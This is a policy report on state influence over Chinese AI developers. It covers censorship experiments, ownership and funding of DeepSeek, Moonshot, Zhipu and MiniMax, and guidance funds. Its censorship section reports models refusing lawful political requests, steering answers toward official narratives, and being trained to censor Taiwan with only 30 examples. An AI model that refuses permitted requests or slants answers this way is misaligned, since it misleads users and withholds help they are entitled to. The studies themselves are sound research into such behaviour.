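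Companies and scholars influenced the rules mainly on cost and feasibility. The political requirements remained, and there is no sign that Baidu tried to remove them. Companies and scholars had less success with rules made a few years earlier. Tanner reports that the public had only three and a half weeks to discuss the intelligence law. During the regulatory crackdown of 2020 to 2022, officials fined or investigated large internet companies without much apparent concern for the economic damage.

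Control tightened again in some areas after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. New rules required companies to label AI-generated content from September 2025. Singer and Sheehan also cite reports that provincial officials were screening DeepSeek's prospective investors and that some of its staff had surrendered their passports, though these reports concern one prized company, not the whole industry. The number of generative AI services filed with the regulator rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan see this as a sign of growing confidence that models can be controlled, but it could also mean that more companies had products to register.

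### The argument from the power to compel

The best defence of the blanket assumption is Ford's argument that what matters is whether the Party could make a company comply, not how often it does. Congress took a similar approach in the 2024 law on TikTok, which treats any company with its headquarters in China as "controlled by a foreign adversary", whoever owns its shares. But the president must also find a significant threat to national security before forcing the sale of an app other than ByteDance's.

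The D.C. Circuit accepted the reasoning. American officials had predicted that ByteDance and TikTok "would try to comply" if Beijing asked them to manipulate what Americans saw. TikTok disputed details of the data it collected and described its safeguards, but the judges decided that the safeguards did not remove the danger. They gave significant weight to the government's assessment, as American courts usually do on national security, so the ruling is weaker evidence about ByteDance than its outcome suggests. The case ended with a majority-American joint venture for TikTok's US business (Wang and Lee, *The Exception That Persists*, 2026).

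Cory (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that no independent court in China can review the state's access to data and that no rule requires disclosure when access occurs. A customer who waits for proof of access may therefore never get it, or may get it only after the data has been taken. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) found that foreign ownership is not a threat in itself but called the Chinese government's legal and extra-legal power over companies based there "unique".

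A simple formula shows what follows for a security planner:

$$\text{expected loss} = P(\text{demand}) \times P(\text{compliance} \mid \text{demand}) \times \text{harm}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Chinese intelligence will ask a supplier for access to a telephone network, a 95% chance that the supplier would comply, and $1 billion of harm if it did. The expected loss is $95 million. If the supplier would refuse half the time, the expected loss would still be $50 million. These invented numbers illustrate why Ford and the FCC put so little weight on whether a company is sincere about its independence.

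The other two terms vary much more. A telecoms supplier with remote access to a national network could do great harm, and intelligence agencies have reason to approach it. The risk is much smaller when a customer runs a downloaded model on computers with no network connection, although the model could still contain a hidden flaw. So even someone who assumes that every Chinese company would obey has good reason to treat some of their products as riskier than others.

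The argument is also much less useful for predicting what a company will build. The power to compel applies to all Chinese AI companies, so it cannot explain why they make different products, and it cannot easily explain changes over time. The intelligence law was in force in 2018, when regulators mostly left AI companies alone; in 2021, when they were cracking down on the technology sector; and in 2023, when they softened the generative AI measures. A forecaster would have learned more from Beijing's priorities in each year and from what the companies could sell.

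*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the official approach with a Chinese slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage includes electricity, data centres, trained engineers and a protected market for domestic chips, and firms then compete on it. Officials can heavily influence products this way without deciding what each lab will make, for instance by steering state-linked data centres away from Nvidia.

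A defender of the blanket assumption can still argue that state power shapes companies' behaviour even when no one uses it. Founders know what happened to companies that displeased Beijing, and Singer and Sheehan see AI companies growing more careful to follow the central government's preferences. This is a good reason to expect Chinese developers to avoid products that would anger the Party, but it is little help in predicting which of the many acceptable products they will choose or whether they will publish their models' weights.

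## What tests of Chinese models show about political control

Chinese AI companies must keep forbidden political content out of the chatbots they offer to the public. To test how thoroughly they do so, researchers have put the same questions to Chinese and foreign models, and the results leave little doubt that the Chinese models censor more. Whether the companies are instruments of the state is a separate question that depends partly on how the censorship gets into a model and how much it varies between companies.

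### Four experiments

In the peer-reviewed 2026 article *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Most concerned subjects that Chinese censors had removed from social media or blocked on Wikipedia, and the researchers usually repeated each question 100 times. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "I cannot". When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were probably not just weaker or more cautious overall.

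The US government's tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. The testers asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. They measured how many misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points each answer agreed with. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* used a larger set of questions and found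 that the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

NIST is not neutral, since the commerce secretary used its DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But its figures are modest, and it described Kimi as relatively uncensored in English, which did not help that argument. Its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covered five areas of capability but no political questions. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, asked the Commerce Department why NIST had reportedly stopped publishing such results.

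In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment to rule out general caution as the reason for refusals. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets of three that differed only in whether the place was Chinese, foreign or invented. Two AI reviewers classified the answers, and people checked a sample of 480. In English, the Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86% of the requests set in China but 24% of those set abroad. When asked to help organise a petition, Kimi provided a detailed plan for a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

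A model can also distort an answer without refusing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese and two foreign open-weight models that interpret images. They ran 21,708 trials in Chinese and English, mostly using politically sensitive pictures. Two AI models judged whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by calling the tanks of 1989 a military parade, and three human experts checked 200 answers. The Chinese models advanced the government's account in 12.9% of their answers, compared with 4.0% for the foreign models. With only nine models, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

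Percentages from different tests are not comparable, because they depend heavily on the questions and the scoring. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, got a far higher figure than NIST did because they asked five Chinese chatbots specifically about false claims that Beijing promotes.

### Data, tuning and filters

Censorship can enter a model through its training data without the developer intending it, because decades of censorship have shaped what people publish in Chinese. Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in one widely used collection of training text. American models learn from such text too. *Model Audit*, a test that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found that every commercial model tested gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in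 English.

After this first training, developers tune a model on examples of the answers they want, which can include refusals and official statements. They can also add a filter, which is separate software on the chatbot's servers that checks questions and answers and can block or replace them.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) treat error messages and identical stock refusals as signs of a filter, and refusals in varied wording as signs of tuning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 646 sensitive topics on DeepSeek's own servers, which sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), a filter in DeepSeek's official app can also overwrite an answer that the model has already begun.

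Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer avoids the company's filter. If the downloaded model answers a question that the app refuses, the filter is responsible. If both refuse, the censorship is at least partly in the weights. The test works only if the app and the download are the same model, which early testers of DeepSeek sometimes overlooked. Fortune (2025) found that a version of R1 on a laptop would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, while the online R1 would not. But the full R1 was too big for a laptop, so the laptop version was a smaller model from another company that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

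Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the weights of the full R1 model contain censorship. They asked it 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and it censored every answer on 66 of the subjects. It usually skipped its normal written reasoning and gave an official statement.

Naseh and colleagues also collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored and other companies' models did not classify as harmful. DeepSeek's V3 censored 13% of them, and the six smaller models trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3%. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so most of R1's censorship probably came from later tuning rather than the original training data. The comparison exaggerates the gap between R1 and the other DeepSeek models because it uses only questions that R1 censored.

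Training a model to censor a topic can take very little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 ordinary examples and trained a small Qwen model on it. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its scores in mathematics and science.

### What obedience proves

The rule binds every provider of public chatbots in China, so a censored answer is poor evidence about who runs the company. It is strong evidence that the state constrains political content, but it doesn't show that an official told DeepSeek to build a reasoning model or Moonshot to sell a coding assistant, especially if a few dozen training examples can produce the censorship.

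The Chinese models also refuse more than the state's own practice would suggest. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often tolerate criticism, which shows the leadership what people are unhappy about, but suppress attempts to organise. The models tested by Liu and colleagues partly followed this pattern. They refused far more requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government. But they also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. Three of the four models could reliably tell the two kinds of request apart when asked to classify them.

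A company might refuse too much out of ordinary commercial self-protection, because angering a regulator is riskier than disappointing a user. But Liu and colleagues could not rule out general safety training or the training data as the cause of the excess refusals. The four American models, which no Chinese regulator oversees, also refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. A model's refusal to help with Chinese politics therefore does not prove that the Party controls its developer, although the pattern was much stronger in the Chinese models.

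### Differences between companies and languages

Differences between Chinese companies are more informative, because they all face the same rule. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, asked four models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. Claude scored how far each answer shifted from the question's subject to China. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. The table gives the share of answers that shifted substantially on the ten most sensitive topics, and the share of answers about Taiwan that were censored.

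| Model | Ten topics, English | Ten topics, Chinese | All topics on Taiwan, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |

The companies evidently have little freedom on Taiwan's status. Even Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine included the statement that Taiwan belongs to China. The companies seem to have more choice on other subjects. A Chinese technical standard requires acceptable responses to at least 90% of a set of test questions, and a model can pass by refusing or by answering within official limits. Moonshot and Alibaba apparently met this standard in different ways.

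These figures do not rank the companies by loyalty. CEIAS asked each question once per language and used OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosts, which may add instructions. Qwen did best on CEIAS's ten topics, but in the image tests by Yang and colleagues, the newest Qwen model had the highest rate of official framing, 33%. Over four generations of Qwen models, that rate rose from 4.8%, while outright refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Users may prefer a fluent answer to a refusal, so Alibaba could have had a commercial reason for the change. The models also differed in size and design, and nobody outside Alibaba knows whether the change was deliberate.

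Comparing answers across languages is a better test of purpose. NIST found that the official line was more common in Kimi's Chinese answers than in its English, Spanish or Arabic ones, which fits a company trying to satisfy a regulator at home. If Beijing were using Kimi to persuade foreigners, one would expect the line to be at least as common in the other languages. Noels and colleagues compared 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found that censorship was mostly aimed at each provider's domestic audience.

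This evidence also has limits. The training data alone could explain part of the difference, since prompting in Chinese roughly tripled official framing in both Chinese and foreign image models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Counting only refusals can also miss censorship in Chinese, because the models Liu and colleagues tested often redirected users in that language without openly declining to answer.

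Comparing a company's domestic app with its foreign edition would be even more revealing, because the 2023 measures exempt services not offered to the mainland public. A much freer foreign edition would suggest that the company censors only where it must. An equally restricted one would be harder to interpret. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 worldwide with the censorship in its weights, but it may have done so because a second version would cost money to maintain and because people in China can download the weights too.

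### Whether official framing travels abroad

Colville, Yang and colleagues argue in *Guided Intelligence* that Chinese models guide users toward official narratives through selective answers as well as refusals. For this study, done for the China Media Project with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, they tested models from ten companies, including foreign products built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of such guidance. Developers who tried to remove it struggled. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen that echoed Beijing's account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

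This is a serious argument about the models' effects, and it does not depend on the companies following orders. But the framing does not always spread. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, an American company that sells custom models. CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, and found that the new model did not inherit the censorship. CTGT has a commercial interest in that result and tested only one pair of models, but the nearly uncensored small versions of R1 also support that result.

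The Ugandan developers modified Qwen itself, so its original tuning could survive in the weights. CTGT used DeepSeek's answers to train a different model, so censorship would pass to it mainly through those answers. The Taiwan experiment suggests that even a few censored examples could be enough to pass it on, so a developer who distils a Chinese model should check the training set for them.

Censorship has done little to deter foreign users. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that when Baidu launched Ernie in 2023, observers expected censorship to hold Chinese models back. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. In February 2026, Chinese models accounted for more than half of the text that AI models processed worldwide, according to a Chinese newspaper that Wang cites. Some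 customers hesitate. CTGT's chief executive told Albergotti that financial firms worry about skewed answers on subjects such as China's property market.

Many foreign customers use Chinese models to write software and may never ask about Tiananmen Square. As long as they keep buying, a Chinese company has little commercial reason to pay for an uncensored version for foreign markets, even if it doesn't want to spread the Party's views.

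## Who owns, funds and buys from the companies

A government body can own part of an AI company without being listed as a shareholder, and even a listed government shareholder can have almost no say in what the company does. Share registers, listing documents and leaked financing terms are usually better evidence of a company's independence than its founder's assurances, but they take some care to interpret.

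### Money, votes and hidden owners

An economic interest is a share in a company's value and profits. Voting control is the power to choose its directors and make its major decisions. The two usually go together, but a company can separate them by giving the founder's shares extra votes, or by having investors invest through a partnership that the founder runs.

Look-through ownership is a stake calculated by tracing each registered shareholder back to its ultimate owners. The calculation multiplies the stakes along each chain of owners and adds up the chains that lead to the same owner:

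$$\text{look-through stake} = \sum_{\text{chains}} s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n$$

The state-owned phone company China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money in a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). That works out to an indirect stake of about 1.3%. China Mobile cannot vote that stake because a company owned by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs the partnership.

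Many Chinese start-ups also have two layers. Venture investors buy shares in a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company beneath it. A separate company in China runs the business, employs the staff and holds the licences. Anyone can look up the Chinese company's shareholders, but the holding company's register is generally secret unless that company lists its shares. As WireScreen points out, government bodies hold their shares in the Chinese company. Anyone searching Chinese records will therefore find state money more easily than money from foreign funds.

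Contracts rather than shares often connect the Chinese company to a holding company abroad. These contracts can pass the Chinese company's profits to the holding company, so a 10% stake in the Chinese company does not necessarily carry a claim on 10% of the group's profits.

### Five companies in August 2026

On 6 August 2026, WireScreen traced the owners of the five leading independent developers.

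| Company | Founders | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: 81.6% economic interest | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1% of the Beijing company |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: 22.7% of the shares, but 72.1% of the votes at listing | No figure given |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together: 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
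| StepFun | No current figure | Shanghai state investors, percentages not yet known |

Moonshot's 18.1% is the most surprising figure. None of the Beijing company's thirteen direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen found eighteen government bodies further up the ownership chains. The national pension fund has 7.4% and Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, while fourteen of the eighteen have less than 1% each. These owners would find it hard to act together even if they had votes. The pension fund is also presumably investing for a return.

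A broader definition of the state would raise the 18.1% figure, because WireScreen lists state enterprises (4.5%), guidance funds (3.6%) and state-linked insurers (1.8%) separately. But the figure covers only the Beijing company, so it could overstate the state's share of the whole group. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%, and the company has never confirmed one. Alibaba may well own more of the group than all eighteen government bodies combined.

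WireScreen has a commercial interest in the idea that share registers hide important owners, but some of its figures are easy to check. Its percentages for Zhipu come from the company's listing prospectus, and 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) gives the same 0.28% for DeepSeek. The Moonshot total is WireScreen's own calculation.

Look-through calculations can also attribute a stake to the wrong owner. WireScreen attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0% to Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders, and describes this as personal exposure. But Tencent, like many Chinese internet companies, makes some domestic investments through companies that its founders own on paper. The two stakes total 2.7%, close to the 2.9% that Tencent's own investment in DeepSeek would have bought, so they are probably Tencent's stake, held in the founders' names.

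### DeepSeek's first outside money

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, was DeepSeek's only funder until June 2026, according to Sacra, a market-research firm. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the reported figure in April was at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. The sums grew quickly, and by May reporters expected the state to lead the investment. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, wrote on 19 May that "the check came from the Chinese government" and named the Big Fund, the government's chip investment fund, as lead investor. In early June, Lin also described a state-led round but named the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund instead.

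Neither fund led DeepSeek's funding round. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* (Jiang and Chen) reports that the company raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) and that Liang himself was the largest backer, putting in about 20 billion. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) puts the national AI fund's contribution at about 980 million yuan, which is 2% of the total.

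The confusion between the two state funds is understandable because the national AI fund's initial 60 billion yuan came from the Big Fund's third phase. The May reports may also have described the negotiations correctly. If so, either the state chose to invest less or Liang chose to accept less, and outsiders do not know which.

The national AI fund seems to have paid the market price. It invested 980 million yuan for 0.28% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 350 billion yuan. 证券时报 estimated 320 to 350 billion yuan from other investors' disclosures. At the fund's price, the 8.52% that went to the other outside investors was worth about 30 billion yuan, roughly what they paid. That leaves no new shares for Liang's 20 billion yuan, so his money probably entered the company in some other form.

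### Two readings of the same terms

Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed its shares sooner. The national AI fund invested directly, kept its votes and avoided the lock-up, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*.

The fund's 0.28% of the votes in DeepSeek cannot block anything, and the reported terms do not include a board seat or a veto. The government would have needed much better terms to run the company through its shares. The fund's direct stake does let it inspect the company's accounts, a right Chinese law gives registered shareholders. People who see DeepSeek as an arm of the state can also point out that the fund got votes while Tencent, which invested ten times as much, got none.

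The national AI fund may also have taken a direct stake for bureaucratic reasons. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that one state investor stayed out of DeepSeek's next round because its rules barred it from joining the partnership structure. If the national fund has a similar rule, it needed a direct stake regardless of its aims. But DeepSeek made an exception for the national fund and apparently not for the other investor, which suggests that a fund set up by central ministries is harder to refuse.

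Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that the state was buying a stake in DeepSeek to coordinate the company's products with the rest of China's AI industry, especially its chipmakers. The more DeepSeek adapts its models to Chinese chips, the more other developers will want those chips. This is a plausible motive for the fund, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the stake's effects, because DeepSeek released V4, a model that runs on Huawei's chips, in April, two months before the fund invested. The prospect of state money might have encouraged that work, but so would a shortage of Nvidia chips.

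### The autumn round

DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October 2026, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied 27% of the new money, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises details from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The table combines these figures with the reported totals for June. The last two rows before the total are calculated from them.

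| Investor | June, billion yuan | October, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| Other state investors | almost none | about 27 |
| Everyone else | about 15 | about 57 |
| Total | about 51 | 105.5 |

The other state investors include China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and two investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities. State investors bought about 4.6% of DeepSeek at the October valuation, raising their total economic interest to nearly 5%, from 0.28% in the summer. Counting only the state's share of each investor would give a lower figure, because private shareholders own part of China Mobile and some of the others.

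Almost none of this money came with votes. The new investors joined another partnership, on the same non-voting terms as in June, and a company that is 99% Liang's runs it. The national AI fund's stake rose to 0.3925%, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). Liang's economic interest fell to about 67.4%, as IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports. The result depends heavily on which measure of ownership one uses:

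| Owner | Shares in own name | Economic interest | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.6% | 67.4% | about 99.6% |
| Tencent | none | about 4% | none |
| China Mobile | none | about 1.3% | none |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% |

Liang's 99.6% of the votes is an inference. He had all the votes before the June round, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. If he still controls DeepSeek's largest registered shareholder, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en, he votes all the shares except the national fund's. The Tencent figure is based on the assumption that Tencent paid the same price as the national fund in June.

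The state's share of the money rose sharply because DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partway through, and a company that needs 100 billion yuan in China will find it hard to avoid state-owned investors. DeepSeek wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst, and the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the talks. Some state-owned investors also had business reasons to take part. CITIC Securities is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing, and the phone companies run data centres. Lin had already observed that DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors who could provide computing power, and attributed this to scarcity more than political alignment.

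The way DeepSeek treated its investors also makes a state takeover unlikely. According to 杨, it vetted them, gave them little information and told those who wanted better terms that there was nothing to negotiate. A government that wanted to control DeepSeek through ownership would probably not have let its companies invest some 27 billion yuan on those terms. The government may have thought it did not need votes because it can put pressure on Liang in other ways, but ownership records cannot be used to check this.

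### How much of the money is venture capital

Chinese AI companies get only part of their money from venture capital, though an American observer may assume that their founders depend on it. HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the American venture capital firm Sequoia, has stakes in four of the five companies. But DeepSeek was funded by hedge-fund profits when it became famous. In DeepSeek's two funding rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money, state investors 19% and Liang about 13%. Venture capital and private equity firms supplied the remaining quarter or so.

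Tencent and Alibaba finance companies that compete with their own models. Tencent has stakes in all five developers, while Alibaba has invested in three and is the largest outside shareholder in MiniMax, with 12.6%. Alibaba has reportedly paid for some of its stakes partly in cloud credits, which tie the start-ups to its data centres. Zhang notes that Microsoft, Google and Nvidia have made similar investments in American labs, so the comparison with Silicon Valley is a good one here.

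Traditional venture capital has shrunk. Leia Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of all Chinese venture investment in 2018, but about 20% in 2023. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14% of new venture money in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. American restrictions drove foreign investors away, while new financial rules and Beijing's crackdown on internet companies discouraged private Chinese investors. In 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of new commitments to venture funds.

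Lazarus cites figures from the data company PitchBook showing that AI deals with government-linked investors rose from fewer than ten a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025. Total investment in Chinese AI companies fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to about $10 billion or $11 billion a year from 2024. DeepSeek's October round alone was larger than that, so the 2026 total will be higher.

Chinese venture money also comes with harsher conditions. More than 80% of venture and private equity deals there include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a deadline for listing. About two-thirds of these clauses make the founder personally liable. Investors have pursued founders' own assets, and founders who cannot pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors. DeepSeek's investors accepted almost the opposite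 terms, but a founder under a redemption clause has a strong reason to list quickly and avoid long research projects. American founders can usually try again after a company fails, so anyone who assumes that Chinese founders under these clauses share a Californian attitude to risk will misjudge them.

Stock markets have become another source of money. MiniMax raised HK$16 billion from shares and convertible bonds in July 2026, six months after it listed in Hong Kong. Its share price and Zhipu's later fell sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell. DeepSeek reportedly plans to file for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026 (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). The prospectus should clarify some of the voting and special rights that outsiders now have to infer from leaks.

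Beijing also limits whose money the companies can take. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance. This state constraint makes domestic investors, including state ones, more important even if no official tells a company to choose them.

### Guidance funds

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a government body sets up to steer capital to favoured industries. By the end of 2024, these funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion), according to Leia Wang. That total counts promised rather than paid-in money and includes funds for building infrastructure. Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of guidance funds' capital went to companies with some connection to AI.

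National funds seldom pick start-ups themselves. A national venture fund launched in 2025, for example, invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds. Private venture firms typically manage the smaller funds and choose the companies. State money can therefore reach a start-up like Moonshot without any official choosing it. This layering also explains how eighteen government bodies can have a stake in a company without appearing on its register.

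Each layer adds its own aims. Guidance funds may plan for fifteen or twenty years, but local officials change posts every three to five and want results that help them win promotion. They often attach a reinvestment requirement (*fantou*) to the support, under which the company must bring business back to the area that funded it. This requirement usually affects where a company opens an office or factory more than what its models can do.

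Guidance funds have more influence on which industries attract founders. After the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023, provinces and cities set up funds for them. More than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. Wang thinks this herding wastes capital but also builds industries quickly, as it did with electric cars. An entrepreneur who chose robots because funding was available was responding to a state priority, even if no official ordered it.

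State bodies supply most new venture money in China, so almost any start-up that raises yuan, even a purely commercial one, will have some state capital. State capital is therefore weak evidence of state direction. The rights that came with the money, and whether the company could have raised it elsewhere, are more informative.

### Golden shares

In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies bought a golden share in ByteDance, which gave it 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. One of the three owners was the China Internet Investment Fund, which the Cyberspace Administration helped set up. In January 2023, the fund took 1% of a Guangzhou subsidiary in Alibaba's media business.

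Though much smaller than the 18.1% stake in Moonshot, these stakes are better evidence of state influence, because an official on the board learns of plans early and can object before the company acts. But the best-known golden shares are in businesses that publish news, video or social media posts. TikTok told American senators in 2022 that ByteDance's subsidiary had needed the arrangement to get a news licence for its Chinese apps. TikTok is an interested party, but its explanation fits this pattern, which suggests that the state mainly wants a say over content. This does not show that the same director helps decide how ByteDance trains its models.

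The investor's name doesn't show whether a stake is a golden share. The China Internet Investment Fund also invested in the robot maker Unitree, alongside private companies such as Meituan. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek resembles a golden share in its size and its exemption from the usual terms, but the reported terms don't include the special rights that give a golden share its power.

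### What the customers show

DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to 钛媒体. Over the same period it spent about 11 billion yuan on computing infrastructure. Sacra estimates that most of its revenue comes from developers who pay to use its models over the internet. For now, DeepSeek depends far more on its investors than on any customer, but its sales are growing fast and had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by September.

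Lin proposes judging a company's ties to the state by its revenue from government customers, whether it provides services the state cannot get elsewhere, and whether its senior staff hold official posts, belong to the Party or previously served in the government or military. Zhipu and MiniMax make a useful comparison because both had to publish prospectuses before listing.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
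| Sales before listing | About 85% of revenue from installing models on customers' own computers (first half of 2025) | Over 70% of revenue from outside mainland China (first nine months of 2025) |
| Senior people | Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a professor at Tsinghua, a state university | Its founder, Yan Junjie, came from SenseTime, a private company |
| Main products | Models for businesses and institutions | Consumer apps for chatting with AI characters and making videos |

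MiniMax made most of its sales outside mainland China. Mainland customers supplied less than 30% of its revenue, so the Chinese government could not have supplied more than that. The government's share was probably far lower, since many of those customers were people using MiniMax's apps.

Zhipu's 85% figure is harder to interpret. Government offices and state-owned companies often insist on running models on their own computers to keep sensitive data on site. Private banks and manufacturers want this too, for the same reason. The figure is therefore consistent with large government sales but does not establish them. Both companies' sales may also have changed considerably since they listed.

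Zhipu has closer ties to state institutions through its staff, though a university post is a weak sign of state direction because universities produced much of China's AI industry, as they did America's. Party membership seems less common among the industry's leaders than the assumption of blanket state control would suggest. The Wire China profiled 52 prominent people in Chinese AI in February 2025, and only seven were known Party members. Most of the seven were officials or laboratory directors, and one was a chief executive.

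It is harder to say whether Zhipu offers the state anything unique. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so a ministry with capable engineers could install one without Zhipu's help. A version built for a particular agency would be much stronger evidence of a special relationship, but neither company has much reason to publicize such work.

On the available evidence, Zhipu is closer to the state than MiniMax. Ranking the companies by government shareholding would have put Moonshot ahead of both, but Moonshot reaches many of its American customers through US cloud services such as Amazon's. The number of state shareholders in a company evidently doesn't show how important state customers are to it, so a regulator who looks only at shareholders could restrict the wrong company.

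Lin's indicators include no threshold for counting a company as integrated with the state, and a company could hide government sales by selling through a contractor. Selling to a government also doesn't make a company an instrument of the state. Palantir earns much of its revenue from American agencies, but few people would conclude that the US government sets Palantir's goals. A large government customer can still change what a company builds, especially if that customer would be hard to replace.

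## Statistical studies and experiments on Chinese firms and the state

Economists and legal scholars have used data on thousands, and sometimes millions, of Chinese firms to study how state money usually affects the companies that accept it. Ownership records can't answer that question because they only show who holds a stake in a particular company.

### Whether fund managers want government money

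*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) tested whether managers of private Chinese firms object to having the government as an investor, which they would have little reason to do if their firms were simply arms of the state. It studied managers of venture capital and private equity funds, who raise money from outside investors and choose which companies to put it into. About half of the 7,974 active investors in the data had some state ownership, and on average these invested about six times as much as the private ones.

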